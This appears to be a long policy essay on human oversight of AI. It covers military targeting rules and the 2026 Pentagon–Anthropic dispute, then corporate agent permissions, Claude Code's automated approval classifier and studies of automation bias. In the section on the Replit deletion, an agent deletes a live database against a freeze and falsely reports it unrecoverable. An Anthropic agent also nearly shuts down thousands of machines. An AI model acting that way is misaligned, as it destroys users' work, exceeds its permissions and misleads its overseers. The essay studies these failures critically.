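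The government ended Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply chain risk. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, issued a preliminary injunction in the dispute, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington denied the company's emergency request for a stay.

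The United States went to war with Iran the day after it ended the contract, and the military reportedly still used Claude to help organize the first strikes. The Pentagon evidently could not replace a model it used in combat as soon as it ended the contract.

Both sides had reasonable concerns. An army can't base its plans on software that a supplier might withdraw during a war. But a supplier often knows its model's weaknesses better than the customer does, and a contract is one of the few ways it can act on that knowledge.

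Other suppliers were more willing. Press reports from April, cited by Fudan University, said Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly stated that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision. Fudan's analysis adds that it is harder for any one supplier to enforce its own policy when an army has several. This fits the competitive account of adoption, because a supplier that insists on a limit can lose the business to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer to keep it.

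### NSPM-11 and the missing rewrite

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. It also repealed the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security.

The memorandum takes the Pentagon's side in the Anthropic dispute. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, materially change, or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The restriction on changes could help safety, since a unit that has tested an agent would know when a supplier wanted to alter it. But a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would need the government's agreement to switch the system off.

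The administration's critics and supporters can both find evidence in the memorandum. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure that AI is reliable and that people can monitor and correct it. The civil-liberties group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses the memorandum's promises about rights as lip service. Those promises do lack the deadlines that the orders to adopt AI have. But the memorandum also takes the concrete step of giving officials 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI.

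The new directive was due by 3 September. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the department has kept the sentence on human judgment. The department may have missed the deadline or finished the directive without releasing it.

Just Security recommends updating the 2023 text with clearer definitions. In its example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The officer selected the formation, and the text leaves unclear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks. Settling this in a revision would probably do more for human judgment than adding another general statement of principle.

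A yearly review has advantages for a technology that changes this fast, and it follows Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. But it also gives officials who dislike a precaution a new chance each year to remove it.

### A reported change to targeting doctrine

The Pentagon may already have changed the human role in a separate document, a revised targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reported on 25 June. According to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, officials approved the revision in April without announcing it, and it moves commanders from starting strikes to monitoring strikes that AI has started. Commanders could still veto an attack, but might have only seconds to do so.

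If this is accurate, it is a larger change than anything in NSPM-11. But the blog is interpreting a news report about a text the Pentagon has not released, and it seems to draw its boldest conclusion from a single sentence. A doctrine that allows this arrangement only for incoming missiles would be a much smaller change than one that allows it for every target.

Senior officers describe current practice differently. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper as saying in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This assurance is less informative than it sounds, because a commander with a few seconds to veto an attack could be said to make the final decision. The two accounts may therefore be compatible.

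### The Senate's draft law

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The Republican majority accepted language based largely on a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. A statute would be harder to change than a directive, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.

Liang reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that people must have "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". For this, the draft requires that people be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control if something fails. The weapon must also record the data and logic it used to select targets. These requirements are better protections than the phrase alone, because an inspector can check whether a stop button works or a record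 exists.

The draft would also write the senior review into law and set criteria for testing. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to confirm that weapons work under realistic conditions. But that requirement would accomplish little without staff to run the tests, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

A new repository would collect failures, unintended behavior and near misses. That could help with the secrecy that Sagan found in American nuclear forces, though operators who expect blame would still have a reason to leave things out.

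The draft also forbids using AI to decide on the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon. This limit is simple, like "no gas", but it covers only the final decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that out. A president could therefore make the decision personally but rely on a list of targets that an AI model had prepared.

The House committee's version is shorter. It would require the Pentagon to update its policy on many of the same subjects, but would leave most of the details to it. The two chambers would have to agree on one text.

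The bill had probably not become law by the end of November. The Senate draft would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, and the Pentagon memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained still included plans in case Congress did not pass a law creating it. The final bill could keep the Senate's rules, adopt the House's milder ones or drop both.

### Britain and Australia

American allies use similar language. The Cove compares the policies of several governments. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and a related document says that "meaningful human control" depends on context. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states endorsed meaningful human control in a joint statement at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, but Australia did not join them.

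Australia adopted a general policy on military AI in March 2026. It requires AI to be lawful, consistent with the defence department's values and subject to proportionate controls. The policy does not specify what an officer must do when a machine recommends a target.

The Cove illustrates the problem with the example of an Australian commander who receives a recommendation from an AI model that an ally supplied, based on intelligence the ally collected. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal officer's advice. The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, and has to invent a procedure on the spot.

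The article suggests procedures that units could try now, such as reading out the model's name and the source of its data before approval, or requiring a second officer for riskier strikes. The *Langley*'s crews developed their precautions in a similar way. Such procedures would probably help officers more in practice than adding another qualifier to the term "human control".

The commander's problem also shows that an army using an ally's software can end up bound by the rules built into it. If the American tool gives officers ninety seconds to decide, an Australian policy requiring careful judgment will be hard to follow, however it is worded.

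### Does human approval catch mistakes?

These rules all assume that people will reject a bad recommendation often enough to matter. Experiments on automation bias give reasons to doubt this.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students respond to events in a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer aid that alerted them to events and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, but the experimenters made it miss a few events and give wrong advice about others. The gauges were always accurate. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time.

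Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too, though less easily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

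Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to war in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among people who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make some of them worse at checking an agent's work.

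In a later flight-simulator study, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events and follow wrong advice. This weakens the case for The Cove's proposal of a second officer, at least if both officers look at the same screen. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss events. Another of their experiments found that people made fewer of these errors when they knew they would have to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. An army could apply this by judging its reviewers on the errors they catch instead of how fast they clear the queue.

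None of these experiments tested soldiers with current AI agents, and following a machine's advice can be sensible if the machine is usually better than the person. But real operations have produced similar failures. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen. The Patriot system misidentified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

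The Israeli army's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza is disputed. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that some officers approved Lavender's recommendations after about twenty seconds. The army replied that Lavender was only a database for comparing intelligence sources, and called the magazine's figures baseless.

A weak check can be useful. If a brigade's officers catch only a quarter of the logistics agent's serious errors, they still prevent some shortages. But the check does harm if the supply depot relies on it and stops questioning requests that look wrong.

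### The school in Minab

Palantir's Maven Smart System, the American military's main targeting system, grew out of the drone-footage project that Horowitz wrote about in 2018. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the U.S. Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. By March 2026 every American regional command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

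Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Officers may have had longer than that to decide on each one. If twenty of them had shared the approvals around the clock, each would have had almost half an hour per target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war.

One American strike early in the war hit a girls' school in Minab and killed about 120 children. *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. NOTUS reports that the data labelled the school as a military facility. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that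 he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

The public evidence therefore supports the claim that old data contributed, but it is not enough for a firm conclusion about AI. People made targeting mistakes from old data long before language models existed. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after analysts located the wrong building and outdated databases failed to catch the error.

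If the school was wrongly listed, a human approver could have read the recommendation carefully and still approved it, because it would have matched the database it came from. To catch the error, the approver would have needed independent evidence, such as a recent photograph, and enough time to look at it. None of the phrases about human judgment, oversight or control requires this. An officer who checks a resupply request against the fuel reports that misled the agent would have the same problem.

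### The case for faster rules

People who want to loosen the rules mostly argue that delay is dangerous too. The January strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". NSPM-11 says earlier administrations' bureaucracy kept good tools from the troops. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are working on weapons that detect movement and fire automatically.

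CSIS makes the most detailed case for autonomy. Most drones need a radio link to a pilot, so an enemy can make them useless by jamming it. Russia already uses the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find and attack targets without a link, and that learns from every mission. CSIS argues that the United States cannot match this by deliberating and should begin experimenting in its own exercises. Autonomy could also save American lives. When Iran shot down an F-15E in April, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft.

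This is a good argument for testing autonomous weapons quickly, but a weaker one for using them before the tests are finished. CSIS itself wants software to record how it reached a decision and wants the directive to cover more systems. Jamming also doesn't justify removing people from decisions made at a headquarters that can still communicate.

### The case for firmer rules

Those who want stricter rules make a practical argument as well as a moral one. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, warned that hasty changes could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The United States might lose its bases in an allied country, or its right to fly over, after an accident there. Gallego adds that an adversary who knew this could trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an accident. The senator also told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision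 to kill makes it easier to go to war.

Gillibrand argues on moral grounds that a decision to kill needs "a conscience, not just an algorithm". On this view, better tests would not be enough, because even a machine that never hit the wrong target would be making a decision that belongs to a person. A supporter of faster rules could accept everything Gallego says about testing and still disagree with Gillibrand.

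Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, doubts that any detailed policy will last, since new inventions could make it obsolete within six months. This is a real problem for rules about what machines can do, but less of one for the Senate's requirements that people be able to stop a weapon and that the weapon keep records, because those would make sense for almost any model.

Horowitz is less worried about the rewrite than many Democrats are, because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. He still wants Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. His confidence is probably justified for failures that endanger American troops, since commanders have good reason to reject a weapon that might hit their own side. They have less to lose from an error like the one reported at Minab, where the weapon may have worked properly and the people who died had no influence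 over what the Pentagon buys.

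## How are firms deciding what AI agents may do?

Most firms have no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Their rules for AI agents come largely from the default settings of the products they buy, which administrators and employees then adjust. Some of those defaults changed substantially in 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask a person for approval before it changed a file or ran a command, but software now gives most of those approvals.

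### How many firms use AI?

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In the survey covering late September and early October 2026, 24.6% said they used AI, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to a chart of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculates a higher rate, 40.7%, for firms with at least 250 employees.

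Comparisons with earlier years are difficult because the Census Bureau changed its survey question. According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), the share of firms that reported using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau had been asking whether firms used AI to produce goods and services. It then asked whether they used AI in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%.

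Other sources give higher numbers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September. That figure seems to come from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers probably try new software sooner than most businesses do. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

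These figures mix chatbots with agents, so a bakery that asks a chatbot to word a sign counts the same as a bank that runs agents overnight. *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (Malik, 2025) analyzed Census data in which about 7% of firms could not say whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks. Those firms are unlikely to have rules for agents.

### Access is not the same as changed work

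Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, give the most detailed picture of AI use inside firms. They work for OpenAI as employees or contractors, and they studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that firms buy and administer centrally. Their main sample covers 1,764 organizations and about 17 million messages, six months after each organization signed up. They also matched some accounts to the finances of American public companies.

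AI use, measured by the text the models produced, grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and roughly half of the growth came from firms that were already customers. Adopters had median revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for other public companies. Use extended well beyond engineers and technical staff, who made up only about 11% of weekly users at the average firm. More than half of all users wrote documentation or other technical text. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer. The managers and executives who can set a firm's rules for AI therefore seem to have less practice with it than the employees who will have to follow those rules.

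This was mostly chatbot use. Chatterji and colleagues say their data do not measure changes in organizational routines, and a firm can buy accounts for everyone without changing how it works.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, comes closer to measuring changed work. It compares ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office tasks. In the four weeks to 11 June 2026, 17.3% of users in outside organizations used Codex, but it produced 63.3% of the text that those organizations generated with the two products. Among OpenAI's own staff, it produced 99.8%. These shares exaggerate Codex's importance, because an agent writes a great deal of text while it works. More than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The nature of their work has probably changed, since nobody can follow three agents line by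 line.

OpenAI's staff are not typical, since they have unlimited use of the tools and work with people who know them well. But outside firms could use much the same models, and Johnston and colleagues infer that the gap depends on things like access to files, managers' expectations and ways of reviewing the work.

Most firms report little effect from AI so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Although 69% of the firms used AI, about nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. McKinsey found in August 2026 that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. These results resemble those of the first electrified factories, which replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts. However, the results would look the same if AI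 were less useful than its sellers claim.

### Where a firm's rules come from

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision and does not follow automatically from what the agent can do. In a firm, several people make parts of that decision, often without consulting each other.

The supplier first chooses an AI agent's default permissions. An administrator can usually change these for the whole firm, and employees can often change them for themselves. The supplier also decides what an approval prompt looks like and how often it appears, which affects whether anyone reads it.

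Access to accounts is a separate decision, usually made by the IT department. If the financial analyst's agent uses the analyst's own login, it can open everything the analyst can, and the firm's records may not show which of them sent an email. A separate account with fewer rights solves both problems, but somebody has to create and maintain it. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) cites a finding that most corporate connections to generative AI lack single sign-on, the system firms use to control their employees' logins. Costa works for an IT services company and offers a framework more than new evidence, but the problem is plausible.

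Logs are easier to set up, because an agent's software can record every command. They help investigators after an accident, but they prevent one only if somebody reads them in time.

The last question is who answers for a mistake. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, to which hundreds of firms contribute, allow AI models to help write code, but only a person may sign it, and that person takes full responsibility for it. This rule is easy to understand and apply, but it puts all the pressure on the signer, who may have to answer for far more code than anyone can read.

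### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code shows how these rules develop in use. When a developer asks it to fix a slow web page, it reads the code, edits some files and runs tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default, which required the developer to approve every file edit and every command. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, found that one request led to around ten actions on average, so even a small job could require several approvals.

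Many developers stopped giving them. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, researchers used software to analyze millions of interactions without reading them. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

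Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is probably part of the explanation, but users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only about a third of interruptions, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

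Stepping in late works only if somebody can undo the action. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its models took for outside customers were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That is about eight in every thousand, and an agent can take a thousand actions fairly quickly. The same analysis found that 73% of actions seemed to have a person involved in some way. Claude classified the actions itself, from limited context, so these figures are rough.

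*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in people who review finished code. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects during 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, and reviewers wrote about a fifth fewer comments by the end. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

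Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust, because reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. I don't think the comments are enough to tell, since better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

 The agents also improved during 2025, and the study has no measure of the code's quality.

### Replacing the approval prompt

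Anthropic responded to this behavior by taking most of the approvals away from people.

| Date | Permissions in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | The user approves every file change and command |
| March 2026 | Automated review becomes available as an option |
| 14 August 2026 | Automated review becomes the default in new sessions for individuals and teams |
| Late October 2026 | Anthropic begins extending the default to most of its other Claude apps |

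Under the new default, called auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks each action before it runs. It is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier keeps blocking the agent, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar option in OpenAI's Codex, in which a second agent gives the final approval.

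The developer in the example can now ask for the faster web page in the evening and look at the result in the morning. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) explains that firms want this because a person who has to approve every command becomes the bottleneck once agents work for hours or several run in parallel.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change mainly on safety grounds. It reports that users approved 97% of the prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful person would also approve nearly all of them.

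An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The company was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about. Developers protecting their own work might do better, but the testers' lack of stake in the code would not explain why their attention fell during a session. The result is consistent with the older experiments on automation bias, and it is much worse than people tend to assume when they write an approval rule.

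Even so, a better check does not guarantee fewer accidents. People missed about 86% of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%, so an agent checked by the classifier would have to attempt nearly eight times as many for the same number to get through. That could happen if firms give unattended agents far more work. According to OpenAI's data, its median researcher generated more than 50 times as much text with AI in June 2026 as seven months earlier. A classifier may also make the same mistake in every firm that uses it, whereas tired developers miss different things.

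Anthropic compared the classifier with people who approve dozens of small steps. It did not test other human checks, such as having people review a plan before work starts. That check may be useful, because users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. Many of those users probably just wanted something else, and a plan can look fine even if a later command is dangerous. But people seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

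The old approval rule had already weakened in the way Vaughan described at NASA. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Unlike NASA's managers, Anthropic measured the drift, published the results and replaced the rule openly. Oddly, though, Anthropic ended up deciding the working rules of some of its customers. Large corporate customers got time to review the change, and any administrator could keep the old setting, but a small firm that did nothing got the new rules by default.

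### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin had told it repeatedly, in capital letters, not to change anything without permission. The agent then reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored the database himself.

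The freeze failed because it was only a text instruction. The agent could still change the live database, and nothing outside the model enforced the freeze. The log was useful only afterwards. If Lemkin had believed the false report about recovery, it could have done more damage than the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that this should never have been possible. Within days the company began separating the databases that developers experiment on from the ones their customers use. It also promised easier restoration from backups and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Software engineers had separated test systems from live ones for decades, but Replit let people without that training build software and had not built the separation into its tool.

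The case shows how quickly a firm can correct a mistake when the harm is obvious and the victim has a large audience. Replit also delivered the fix to all its customers through the product, so none of them had to learn it from a manual. But agents still attempt similar actions. Anthropic says its classifier stopped an internal agent that was about to shut down processes on roughly two thousand machines and delete AI training jobs.

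### Shared protocols and standards

Some of the rules that will outlast any one product are in the standards that connect agents to other software. The most important is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024. It gives every agent the same way to find and use a tool, such as a calendar or a database, so developers don't have to write a new connection for each pairing of agent and tool. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it within about a year. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new part of the Linux Foundation that Anthropic founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The protocol is now well placed to become locked in, as Stephenson's railway gauge did.

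The protocol's November 2025 specification says that there "SHOULD" always be a person able to refuse an agent's use of a tool. In internet standards, "should", unlike "must", lets developers do otherwise if they have a good reason. The specification also recommends keeping logs and defines a way for agents to prove they have permission to use an account, but it acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its safety principles. A tool can be labeled as read-only or potentially destructive, but the agent's software must treat that label as unreliable unless the tool comes from a trusted supplier.

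Two firms can both comply with the protocol even if one asks a person before each payment and the other never does, so using the protocol is weak evidence that a firm's agents are safe. This variation is probably unavoidable in a standard meant for everything from weather reports to bank transfers.

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on some of the gaps. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for evidence on the security of AI agents, and in February it began an initiative on agent standards. Part of the initiative deals with identity, or how a computer system can tell which agent is acting, for whom and with what permission. That would help with the analyst's shared login. But NIST's standards are voluntary, and this work is mainly about attackers and compatibility. A firm can use an identity standard to establish that an approved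 person authorized a payment, but not that the person read it.

### Insurance, contracts and law

Insurers could give firms a reason to follow voluntary standards by charging more to those that ignore them, and some have started to. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup founded to insure agents, publishes a standard for testing, security and accountability, and considers audits against it when deciding what to cover. Another startup, Armilla, arranged cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform worse than they did when the insurer assessed them. This cover rewards firms for measuring their agents' performance, but it might not pay for losses from an agent that was always bad at a rare task, because its performance would not have dropped.

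Many established insurers are instead trying to avoid covering AI. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude it from ordinary business policies, and since January 2026 standard policy forms have offered such exclusions. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that insurers can absorb a very large loss at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by one faulty model. That fear is reasonable, since most agents run on a few model families. Losing cover gives a firm a reason to be careful, but it also means no insurer will compensate the people the firm harms.

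Contracts often shift risk to the customer. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees, which may be trivial compared with the value of a deleted database. Large customers can negotiate better terms or demand logs and notice of updates, but small ones mostly accept what the supplier offers.

Courts and legislatures have been fairly clear that a firm cannot blame its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 bars a defendant who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. These rules encourage precautions without naming any, so a firm can choose whichever work. They help less if the victim can't show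 what went wrong, or if the firm can't pay.

For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, the European Union's AI Act requires oversight by people who are aware of automation bias, and firms must keep logs for at least six months. Most coding and office agents are not classed as high-risk. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

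### Anthropic's pause commitments

AI developers set the defaults for everyone else, so pressure on them matters more than pressure on any one customer. Anthropic is a good test case because it had made an unusually demanding promise. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to pause training more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up with the dangers.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this unilateral commitment. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. According to *Time*, the company would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

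Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone. The company also said that governments had not acted as it had hoped, and that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

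The point about unclear tests is plausible, because a company that must stop its whole business when a test result is bad has a strong reason to read an ambiguous result as good. A looser promise might produce more honest reports, but it also gives outsiders less to hold the company to. The old commitment was closer to Schelling's "no gas", while the new one requires Anthropic itself to judge who is leading and how much risk is significant.

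Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that the change was more evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. Painter also worried that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. In November 2026 the organizers of a statement from the Center for AI Safety cited the dropped commitments when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Critics can fairly add that competition was predictable in 2023, and that a promise to pause was valuable because keeping it would be expensive.

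This is strong evidence for the competitive account, since the company itself cited its rivals as the reason. It isn't conclusive, because a firm that wanted to grow for other reasons could say the same thing. In the same month, Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's contract terms and lost its federal contract, so competition did not remove every limit. The two decisions may differ because refusing one customer means losing some revenue, whereas a company that pauses could lose its place among the leading developers.

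If Anthropic believed its own argument, one would expect it to support rules that bind its rivals too. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. The proposal is consistent with the company's stated reasons, but a leading firm might also propose such laws if it expected smaller competitors to find them harder to meet.

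### Where firms resemble armed forces

Reviewers get tired in armies as well as in firms. Anthropic's experiment therefore gives a brigade some reason to have a classifier check requests automatically, and to save the officer's attention for the few actions that would be hard to reverse. A military version would need its own tests, because an enemy may be trying to deceive both the agent and the classifier.

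Firms get faster feedback, as Replit's quick fix shows. But this feedback does little to prevent rare disasters, because a clean record can mislead a firm's managers, as the early shuttle flights misled NASA's.

A firm may also be unable to pay for the worst damage its agents cause. Suppose a company worth $20 million uses agents that have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $5 million a year, but the company can lose no more than the $20 million it has, so its own expected loss is only $20,000 a year. It would therefore lose money by spending $200,000 a year on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would cost far less than the damage it was expected to prevent. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986, and it applies to any dangerous business that is small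 compared with the harm it can do.

Armies have a similar problem, although they can't go bankrupt. Their commanders usually don't pay for damage abroad, and secrecy can keep the public from learning about it.

Compulsory insurance is one way to make a firm take account of losses too large for it to pay. Insurers once charged less for factories that replaced belts with electric wires, because they had records of many fires and knew what caused them. They have no such records of disasters caused by AI agents, and they won't get them from firms that settle privately with their customers.
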